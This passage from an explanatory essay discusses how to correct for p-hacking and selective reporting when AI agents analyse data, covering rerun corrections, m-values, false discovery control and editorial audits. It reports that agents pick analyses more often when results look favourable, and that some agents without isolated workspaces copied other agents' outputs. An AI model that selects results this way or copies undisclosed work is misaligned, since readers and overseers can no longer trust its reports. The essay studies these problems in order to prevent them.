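Even an honest researcher can't always list the tests that a correction should cover. Someone who notices in a graph that training seems to help women under 30, and tests only that group, has run one test. But as Lazic explains, the correction would have to cover every test the researcher might have run if the data had looked different, and nobody can count those.

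Agents have the same problem when they correct their own results. In the minimum-wage exercise, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and applied Holm's correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the model on parts of the data, it reported between 6 and 194 tests, and 25% to 36% of the reruns settled on an analysis outside the original 26. The reruns produced 129 different analyses in all. Correcting for 26 specifications therefore couldn't guarantee control of false positives, even though it made the result statistically insignificant. A Bonferroni correction for 38 tests would raise the original p-value to 1.

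These self-corrections also discard real effects. Sol chose the same analysis on 49 simulated datasets with a real effect, and 30 of those findings survived whatever correction Sol applied, if any. A correction based on the p-values Sol reports for that analysis when there is no effect would have kept 39.

Journals could avoid counting attempts by setting one stricter threshold for everyone, but researchers would then make more attempts. Suppose journals assume ten attempts and lower the p-value threshold from 5% to 0.5%, while researchers have the resources for 100 attempts on average. In the model from *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking*, the average number of attempts at a false claim rises from 17 to 67. The false positive rate falls from 84% to 33%, but it would have fallen to about 8% if researchers had searched no longer than before. The paper's own threshold allows for this response.

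### Rerunning the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues' correction doesn't need a list of tests. A person can't forget a data set and analyse it again from scratch, but a fresh copy of a coding agent can start over with the same prompt. This makes it possible to measure how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on the result:

1. The agent analyses the full data and saves its chosen analysis as a program. Call its p-value u.
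2. The researcher draws random subsamples, for example 200 of the 2,000 participants, and runs the saved program on each. The p-value is u or lower in some subsamples, which are the favourable ones, and higher in the rest.
3. Fresh copies of the agent analyse subsamples of both kinds. Each copy commits to its own choice of analysis, and only then compares it with the original. The two match if they have the same statistical model, outcome, group of people and null hypothesis.
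4. Let A be the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent chooses the original analysis again, and B the share of the others. The corrected p-value is

uA / [uA + (1 − u)B].

If the claim is false, a fixed analysis gives a p-value of u or lower with probability u. The top of the fraction is therefore the probability that the result looks this good and the agent chooses the analysis, and the bottom is the probability that the agent chooses it at all. Their ratio is the probability of a result this good, given that the agent reports this analysis. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often either way, A equals B and the p-value doesn't change. If it chooses the analysis only when the result is favourable, B is zero and the corrected p-value is 1.

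In the think-tank exercise on immigration, GPT-6-Luna's p-value was 0.0123. It chose the same analysis again on 15.8% of the favourable subsamples and 6.4% of the others, so the corrected value is

0.0123 × 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) = 0.030.

A and B are estimates from a limited number of reruns, so the method calculates an upper 95% confidence limit for the corrected p-value. It accepts a finding only if that limit is below 0.05, as it was for Luna's finding on immigration.

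The subsamples have to look like ordinary data. In early experiments, agents noticed that the codebook gave the wrong number of participants and spent part of their time trying to explain the discrepancy, so the experimenters now change those figures too. They also draw each participant at most once, because an agent might react to duplicate records.

The next table shows how the method performed with Luna. The last column is for a single test chosen in advance. Its value is 5% by design when there is no effect.

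| Data | Reruns per analysis | Significant before correction | After correction | Test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 240 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 5% |
| Simulated trials, no effect | 640 | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Real studies, placebo treatment | 240 | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% |
| Employment up 6.2 points | 240 | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Employment up 9.6 points | 240 | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

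The correction removes nearly all the false positives but misses many real effects of moderate size. Some of these misses occurred because Luna's main outcome was one the programme hadn't changed. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's chosen analyses on new data with the 6.2-point effect, 67.9% were significant.

The 6.2-point effect gives a test chosen in advance almost the same power as in the running example, so the two can be roughly compared. With correction, Luna would report about 50 of the 100 true claims. If the false positive rate is 5%, Luna would also report about 45 false claims instead of 882, and the false discovery rate would be 47%. At the 2% false positive rate measured with 240 reruns, Luna would report about 18 false claims, and the false discovery rate would be 27%. The measured rates of 2% and 5.1% come from only two and five false positives in 99 datasets, so the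 difference between them may be chance. Either way, the false discovery rate would be much closer to the 36% for a single planned test than to the 90% for an unrestricted search.

The method also charges different agents differently for the same question, as the minimum-wage exercise shows.

| Agent | Reported p-value | Same choice, favourable subsamples | Same choice, other subsamples | Corrected p-value | Upper limit |
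|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 0.053 | 0.062 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 0.041 | 0.042 |

Sonnet had the weakest result before correction but is the only one of the three that passes after it. It looked at about 30 results in its original run, so a Bonferroni correction would have multiplied its p-value by about 30. But it would almost always have reported the same analysis whatever the results, so looking at the others did little to raise the risk of a false positive.

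Gunsilius and colleagues also tested the method on a case where they knew the right answer. They gave Luna a list of 108 regressions and a rule for choosing which to report. Under one rule, Luna reported a particular regression if its estimate was negative and significant, and otherwise the most negative alternative. The correction raised the p-value from 0.026 to 0.366, close to the exact value of 0.350. When the rule was to report the same regression every time, the correction left the p-value at 0.026.

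### What the reruns leave uncorrected

The researcher has to write the prompt before seeing any results and not change it afterwards. If the researcher reads the agent's first report, asks for a different outcome and keeps the second report, the researcher has made part of the selection, and rerunning the agent can't reproduce that part. A researcher who tried ten unrelated prompts on a programme that has no effect, and corrected each result properly, would still have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. People normally talk to agents as they work, so this requirement rules out much of everyday use.

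The method also works only if the agent chooses the original analysis again often enough for the rate to be measured. In the simulated trials with 640 reruns, Luna chose it again on about 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others. Luna never repeated 19 of the 99 analyses, so the method produced no estimate for them and treated their findings as not significant. A request to find "something interesting" could make the agent's choices vary so much that the correction rarely works.

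The agent may also behave differently with less data. An effect of 2.8 standard errors in the full data would be only 0.9 standard errors with a tenth of the participants, so the agent may overlook an outcome in the subsamples that it would choose in the full data. Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the link between a favourable result and the agent's choice is at least about as strong in the subsamples as in the full data. If it is weaker, the correction is too small, and running the agent more often won't fix this because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

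The method assumes that participants are independent, or that they belong to independent groups, such as the respondents in each country, that stay together in the subsamples. It doesn't cover stock prices or other data in which each observation depends on earlier ones. It also relies on the agent to describe its analysis accurately. The chosen test must be valid in its own right, because the method doesn't remove bias from unmeasured differences such as motivation.

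Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 for a typical run, so 640 reruns would cost about $1,075 for one finding. That is cheap compared with recruiting thousands more participants, but it is several hundred times the price of the original analysis.

### Comparing a finding with other analyses

Miao and colleagues' agentic bootstrap keeps the data fixed and has agents produce many reasonable analyses of the same question. The m-value measures how unusual the reported result is among them. To calculate it, the researcher finds the share of analyses with results at least as low as the reported one and the share with results at least as high, and doubles the smaller share. An m-value of 0.05 or lower means the result is among the most extreme 5%.

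For the immigration question, they added 20 agents with a neutral persona to the 40 with opposing ones, and pooled every specification the 60 agents had tried. An AI reviewer discarded the flawed ones, which left 4,392. The whole set cost about $100, and researchers can compare any number of published results with it. The middle 95% of the results ranged from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above, so reasonable analyses of the same survey can support strong conclusions in either direction.

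Miao and colleagues compared the set with 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the human results were typical of the set, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. One team's estimate was 12.2 standard errors below zero, which practically rules out chance under its own model, yet its m-value was only 0.03. A reader would want to know which of that team's choices made the estimate so unusual.

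Miao and colleagues see the excess of extreme results as a sign of selective reporting. The excess may also reflect differences in method, since about a fifth of the human analyses used model types that the agents never tried. The set also depends on which agents build it, although a second set built with Codex agreed with the first on 93% of classifications at the 0.05 cut-off.

Gunsilius and colleagues object that anyone can change an m-value by changing the personas. An extremely anti-immigration persona would add strongly negative analyses to the set and make a strongly negative result look ordinary, with no change to the data or the reported analysis. They calculated an unremarkable m-value of 0.23 for Luna's think-tank finding, although the reruns had shown that Luna was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when it looked favourable.

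An ordinary m-value is also weak evidence that a claim is true. All the analyses in the set use data from the same people, so a fluke in that data can appear in most of them and make a false finding look typical. The m-value can show that a result depends on unusual choices, but it can't replace a correction for false positives.

### Finding patterns in the behaviour of AI models

Corrections work much better when an agent can collect new data for every claim it thinks of. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) applied them to agents that look for patterns in how other AI models behave. If an agent suspects, for example, that a model writes longer recipes for a certain dish in French than in English, it can ask the model for more recipes and test the idea on only the new ones.

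When agents relied on their own judgement of the evidence, between about 40% and nearly all of the patterns they reported were false, depending on the search method. Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind then used half of each agent's allotted queries for testing and applied a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that uses e-values instead of p-values.

An e-value is a number that averages at most 1 when a claim is false, so a large one is evidence that the claim is true. It is like the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against chance. A researcher can convert a p-value to an e-value by dividing 1 by twice the p-value's square root, so a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. E-values from successive batches of new data can be multiplied, so two batches with e-values of 5 give 25. Suppose an agent tests ten claims and wants a false discovery rate of at most 10%. A claim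 needs an e-value of 100 to pass alone, but if four pass together, each needs only 25. Unlike the usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg, this 10% limit holds however the claims are related, which suits an agent that tests many variations on one idea.

The correction lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries. One reason is that researchers must set the maximum number of claims in advance, and the correction is based on that maximum even if the agent tests far fewer.

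Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, corrects only for the number of claims the agent tests. That number would normally depend on the results, which would invalidate the correction. DISCO limits this dependence by hiding the target model's answers from the part of the system that chooses what to test next. In the standard version, that part receives only broad categories of evidence, such as weak or strong. DISCO also stops testing a claim after a few rounds or once the evidence is very strong. Across five tasks, it made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee and kept false discoveries within the target.

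Nobody has a complete list of how these models behave, so Madras and colleagues estimated the error rates by retesting every reported pattern with 100 new queries. A pattern can pass that check and still depend on how the agent worded its questions, and they leave counting such patterns to future work.

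## Counting the attempts and auditing the whole search

DISCO can correct for the number of claims it tests because a single program runs every test and keeps count. Most researchers have no such program. An iteration budget, a charge per attempt, a Bonferroni correction and a deflated Sharpe ratio all fail if attempts are undercounted. A researcher who makes 100 independent attempts to support a false claim but corrects for only ten has a 39% chance of at least one false positive, instead of the intended 5%. Gunsilius and colleagues' reruns don't require a count, because they measure how an agent chooses its analysis, but they cover only agents that work from a fixed prompt.

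### How attempts go missing

A count of attempts can be too low even when no one hides anything. In Ryan's search for an investment rule, the agent scored about 200 configurations over three sessions, but its results file has only 47 rows. Of these, 33 record a decision to keep or discard a change, and 14 record other checks. The agent ran the other 150 or so as quick trials inside an experiment without giving them rows, and readers know about them only because Ryan disclosed them. Ryan also counts roughly 25 distinct ideas. A Bonferroni threshold based on 47 attempts would be about four times as lenient as one based on 200, and a threshold based on 25 would be eight times as lenient.

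Attempts can also go uncounted when a session ends. If an economist dislikes an agent's first answer, closes the window and enters the same prompt again, the new log omits the first attempt. If ten agents work in parallel, each keeps its own log, and the economist may save only the one behind the published result. The agents may not work independently, either. When Gao and Xiao ran their stock-market agents without isolated workspaces, some agents found and copied the output of others. An agent that does this could log one analysis after learning the results of several.

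When several teams are searching, nobody has the full count of attempts, because even a perfect log covers only one team's work. The 324 finance papers in Gao and Xiao's larger project draw on 13 natural experiments, or about 25 papers per experiment. No published paper records the attempts of teams that found nothing and gave up.

Published code doesn't fill these gaps. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process, mostly in machine learning. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but they had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Even a full trace covers only one run, so it can't show how many others there were.

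### What papers on AI trading disclose

In finance, the deflated Sharpe ratio requires a count of the strategies tried, yet many papers on trading with language models don't give one. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 such papers in November 2026. Of the 75 that test a trading strategy, 39 don't discuss how many were tried, six raise the issue without giving a number, 23 report a count, and seven report a result adjusted for the search.

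However, 13 of the 23 counts are the number of times the authors reran one configuration with different random seeds, usually three to five. Reruns show how much the result varies by chance, but not how many strategies the authors considered before choosing that one. Excluding these counts leaves 17 papers, or 23%, that disclose their search or adjust for it.

Before the audit, Zhang registered predictions that under 10% of papers would report a count and under 5% an adjusted result. Zhang reports that both predictions were too low. Zhang separated seeds from real searches only after seeing the data, so that split is exploratory.

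Language models did the coding and had to support each entry with a quotation that a script could find in the paper. A second coder that did not see the first one's answers agreed with it on this question for 89% of the 18 papers it checked. The papers come from one curated collection, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Zhang sells research software in this area, but has released the quotations so that others can check the results.

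### When the author chooses the checks

If authors can't or won't supply a reliable count, editors could ask for different evidence. One proposal is to list every reasonable analysis of a claim before anyone sees results, then let the editor choose which ones to inspect. Sekeres explains in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* why it matters who chooses.

Sekeres, an economist at Cornell University, first considers the usual practice, in which an author runs several analyses and shows the editor the favourable ones as robustness checks, which are repeat tests with slightly different choices. Suppose the editor requires five. As in the running example, each check comes out favourable 5% of the time if the claim is false and 80% of the time if it is true, and the checks are independent. An author who can make 20 attempts will find five favourable checks for 0.3% of false claims.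 With 50 attempts the figure is 10%, and with 100 it is 56%.

The editor sees the same five checks in each case. With enough attempts, nearly every claim qualifies, so the share of qualifying claims that are true falls to the base rate, as in Pollanen's model. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* calls the result "an illusion of robustness", because a finding can appear to hold in many versions when the author picked them from a much larger set.

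An editor who knew the author had made 100 attempts could ask for 25 favourable checks instead of five. Fewer than one false claim in a billion would then pass. But this again requires the editor to know the number of attempts, or at least how many the author could have made.

### When the editor draws them at random

In Sekeres's alternative, the editor draws checks at random from the list of reasonable analyses, called the declared analysis set. If the author fixed the list before seeing any results, a random check of a false claim will come out favourable 5% of the time, whether the author has privately run three analyses or 3,000.

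A claim with a 10% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9. A favourable random check multiplies the odds by 16, which raises the probability to 64%. A second favourable check raises it to 97% if the two checks are independent. An unfavourable check divides the odds by 4.75, which would lower the original 10% to about 2%.

The editor publishes a claim if its final probability of being true is high enough. An editor who thinks publishing a false claim does as much harm as publishing a true one does good would set the threshold at 50%. With five random checks, at least three would have to be favourable, since three give a probability of 95% and two give only 21%. The table applies these rules to the 1,000 claims.

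| What the editor requires | True findings | False findings | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five favourable checks chosen by the author, from 20 attempts | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| The same, from 50 attempts | 100 | 93 | 48% |
| The same, from 100 attempts | 100 | 508 | 84% |
| One favourable random check | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| Two favourable random checks | 64 | 2 | 3% |
| Two favourable random checks with a correlation of 0.9 | 75 | 27 | 26% |
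| At least three favourable out of five random checks | 94 | 1 | 1% |

One random check gives the same result as a single preregistered test. But the editor can draw more random checks, and they remain just as strong if the author lets an agent explore the data after declaring the list.

The sixth row is the most realistic for an economist with a single data set. Sekeres admits that assuming independence is a failing of the analysis. If two checks have a correlation of 0.9, a fluke that passes the first will pass the second about 59% of the time. Two favourable checks then raise the probability that the claim is true to 74%, compared with 97% if the checks were independent. The result for three out of five would worsen in the same way.

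### From 50 checks to 7,000

The estimate that the number of robustness checks would have to grow from about 50 to 7,000 comes from earlier work by Sekeres and Nic Fishman, a statistician at Harvard. The blogger dyb summarises their working paper, *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, in a post with the same title. In their model, an author pays for each analysis, stops when another no longer seems worth the cost, and discloses whichever results will most impress the journal.

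In dyb, an agent reproduced a paper's baseline analysis in 14 minutes, while the fastest human reanalysis in a project covering 41 papers took 40 hours, about 172 times as long. Agents then ran alternative specifications for a sample of 103 economics papers to see how strong the results were and how much they overlapped. Successive results within a paper were only weakly correlated (0.15), so dyb counts 100 checks as about 85 independent ones.

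Authors reported a median of 50 regressions. To keep the false discovery rate at 5%, an author would now need 6,994 favourable checks. This increase of about 140-fold is somewhat smaller than the fall in cost.

Fishman and Sekeres calculated the figure of 7,000 checks to show that counting favourable checks is the wrong way to measure evidence once checks are easy to run. They don't want journals to require that many. A stricter p-value threshold wouldn't solve the problem either, since it lengthens the search. In their model, an editor's ability to tell true claims from false ones depends on how much of the search the author discloses. An editor therefore can't distinguish an honest author who runs thousands of analyses and reports a few from one who was fishing for a result.

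They conclude that the unit of evidence should be the entire declared set of analyses. In their system, one agent lists the analyses and a second edits the list before any of them run. A program then runs only the listed analyses and stores a digital fingerprint of each output so that later changes can be detected. Another agent checks for departures from the list. They compared the system's results for 39 papers with reanalyses by human teams. Where the system and the human teams had reproduced the same claim, most of the test statistics differed by less than 0.5.

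The estimate of 7,000 is fragile because it depends on one timing comparison with one company's models. The human reanalyses took 13 days on average, and if those were eight-hour days, the agent's cost advantage would be about 450 to one instead of 172 to one. The correlation of 0.15 may also be too low. About 65% of the variation in the test statistics was between papers. A fluke that affects every analysis of one data set would be part of that 65%, and the model would treat it as a real effect. Neither problem weakens the argument against counting favourable checks, since more overlap between checks would make a long list of them even less informative.

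### Ten published papers

Gao and Xiao's *When AI Analysts Disagree* illustrates what an editor might find in the full set. For each of the ten published papers, their agents listed between 138 and 266 options for decisions such as which observations to include. A separate agent rated 952 of the options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid, and specified the appropriate statistical test before anything was estimated. The alternative analyses combine only the options rated valid.

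The table shows how often the alternative analyses agreed with the published direction, and how often they were also significant at the 5% level. Two papers have two rows each because Gao and Xiao scored two outcomes or two pieces of evidence separately.

| Paper | Analyses | Same direction | Same direction and significant | Choice or check that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | control variables |
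| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | grouping of observations in the test |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | grouping of observations in the test |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | which part of the sample to use |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | which part of the sample to use |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | comparison with groups already treated |
| F, main evidence | 96 | 100% | 67% | not singled out for this part |
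| F, second part | 74 | 68% | 20% | how to measure the treatment |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | data cleaning and test for few groups |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | test based on the actual random assignment |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | allowance for different trends |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | test for an effect before one was possible |

An analysis drawn at random would have supported the first outcome in paper D 78% of the time, but the result in paper C only 3% of the time. Nearly every analysis of paper C had the published sign, but the estimate of uncertainty changed. If a government introduces job training in some towns and not others, people in the same town share local conditions, so 1,000 trainees in ten towns provide much less evidence than 1,000 unrelated people. By the validating agent's standards, paper C had grouped its data too finely when estimating uncertainty. The agent rated the published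 headline choice invalid in three of the ten papers.

Paper J shows why an editor can't judge a claim just by counting significant results. Of the 91 analyses that supported its claim, only one passed a test that checks that no "effect" appears in a period before the programme could have had one.

A claim with a low percentage may still be true, because a modest but real effect might barely reach significance in the original analysis and fall short in most of the others. Gao and Xiao count every analysis equally, even when two are almost the same. They drew only five of the papers at random, and chose three while still building the system and two for their subject matter, so the results can't be generalised to the journal as a whole.

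Other fields may do better. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) tested alternative analyses of medical papers. Of the 579 findings its system fully reproduced, the system flagged alternatives with a major effect on the result for only 55 (9.5%). The study scored the size of the change instead of counting significant results, so the comparison with Gao and Xiao's papers is rough.

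### Who writes the list

A random check is only as good as the list of analyses it draws from, and Sekeres sets three requirements for that list. Someone must write it before seeing the relevant results, or by a procedure that others can audit. It must include the alternatives a reasonable sceptic would raise, and every analysis on it must test the same claim. For the claim that job training raises employment, the list should cover different ways of handling dropouts and different definitions of a job, but not earnings, because training could help people find work without raising their pay.

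Authors know their data best, but they also have the most to gain from a list that favors their claims. Even if they write the list before seeing results, they can weaken the audit by filling it with near copies of one analysis. A false claim passes the first random check only 5% of the time, but one that passes will almost certainly pass the second too. In the running example, two checks would then let through up to 45 false claims instead of two. If authors have already seen the results, they can list more analyses that resemble the successful ones.

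AI agents have no career at stake, but they can still overlook options. In Gao and Xiao's stock-market study, none of the 150 Claude agents used one method, based on relative changes, that 58% of the human teams had chosen. The wording of the agents' instructions may partly explain this. The choice of agent can also matter. To measure trading volume, 34 of 35 Codex agents used shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. An agent that has to list every option might name both shares and dollars. But it would be safer to have agents from several companies draw up the list and a researcher with no stake in the claim check it than to rely on either the agents or the researcher alone.

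Hullman objects to simply counting specifications, so someone also has to judge the quality of each analysis on the list. Sekeres would have editors favour the most informative checks. But authors who can predict which checks an editor will pick have a reason to prepare for those and neglect the rest, so every analysis on the list needs some chance of being picked.

### Searching for a claim that passes

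Even a perfect audit of each claim doesn't stop an author from testing many claims and submitting one that passes. Suppose the editor inspects all 20 independent analyses on a fixed list and requires at least five to be favourable. A single false claim has a 0.3% chance of passing. If an agent tests 1,000 false claims, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes, and the author can submit it with a complete and accurate record of its 20 analyses.

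The harm depends on what share of the claims were true. If 100 of the 1,000 were true, the same rule would pass about 100 true claims and two false ones. But if the agent generated 10,000 claims and only one was true, the rule would pass that claim and about 26 false ones. This is the low base rate problem from the earlier arithmetic, and listing every analysis of the published claim does not reduce it.

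If half the checks had to be favourable, about 4% of false claims would still pass, or 40 of the 1,000, given a correlation of 0.9 between the checks. Only about one in 90 million would pass if the checks were independent. Adding more checks on the same participants therefore can't make up for a search over claims. The editor needs to know how many claims the author tested, and that number is also often missing.

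A registry of claims would help, but only if people follow up the entries. BITSS's *Research-grade AI* describes a project that looked for the results of more than 5,000 hypotheses that researchers had preregistered with the American Economic Association. Eight to nine years later, the project team could find public results for only 42%. Readers can use the registry to count the missing results, which they couldn't do with agent logs kept on private computers.

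Automated screening may encourage this kind of search. In August 2026, Refine, an AI referee that runs technical checks, announced partnerships with two leading publishers in economics. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) models authors who can use the same tool before they submit. In the model, they fix whatever it flags without improving the underlying research, and if fixing is easy enough, every paper passes. An author with an agent could privately run a journal's audit on hundreds of claims and submit the few that pass.

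### Showing that a log is complete

A log is most convincing when the researcher doesn't control it. If a statistical agency runs every test on its own server, its log also includes failures, restarts and requests from other teams. The agency would have to run tests this way to charge for them. It could publish the total number of tests for each data set without revealing anyone's hypotheses.

Logs that researchers keep themselves need an outside check. An auditor could compare them with the AI company's bills. At about 32 cents per estimate, ten logged analyses should cost about $3.20, so a $300 bill would call for an explanation. It wouldn't prove that analyses were left out of the log, because rereading papers and debugging code also cost money. The bills could also miss analyses run through another account or with a model on the researchers' own computers.

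Placebo data would give stronger evidence. A data provider could shuffle the treatment records in some of the files it releases, and reveal this before anyone publishes. If researchers log every analysis, the first one they run on a shuffled file should be significant about 5% of the time. If the first entry were significant in 20 of 100 such logs, chance would be very unlikely to explain it, and the researchers would probably have looked at results before their logs began. The test would waste the time of human researchers, but a provider could run it on research agents for a few dollars each.

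A complete log also protects researchers who have a good reason for another attempt. The first script in Zhang's audit selected the wrong papers for one question, which guaranteed an answer of 100%. The corrected script gave 98%. Zhang kept both outputs, so readers can see that the second run corrected an error rather than sought a more favorable result. A strict limit of one analysis would have prevented the correction.

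None of this works for data that people have already downloaded, but surveys such as NHANES release new data every few years. Researchers could register their claims and declared analysis sets before a release, and editors could run their random checks on the new data alone. The researchers couldn't have chosen those sets to fit the new results, whatever they had tried on the old data.
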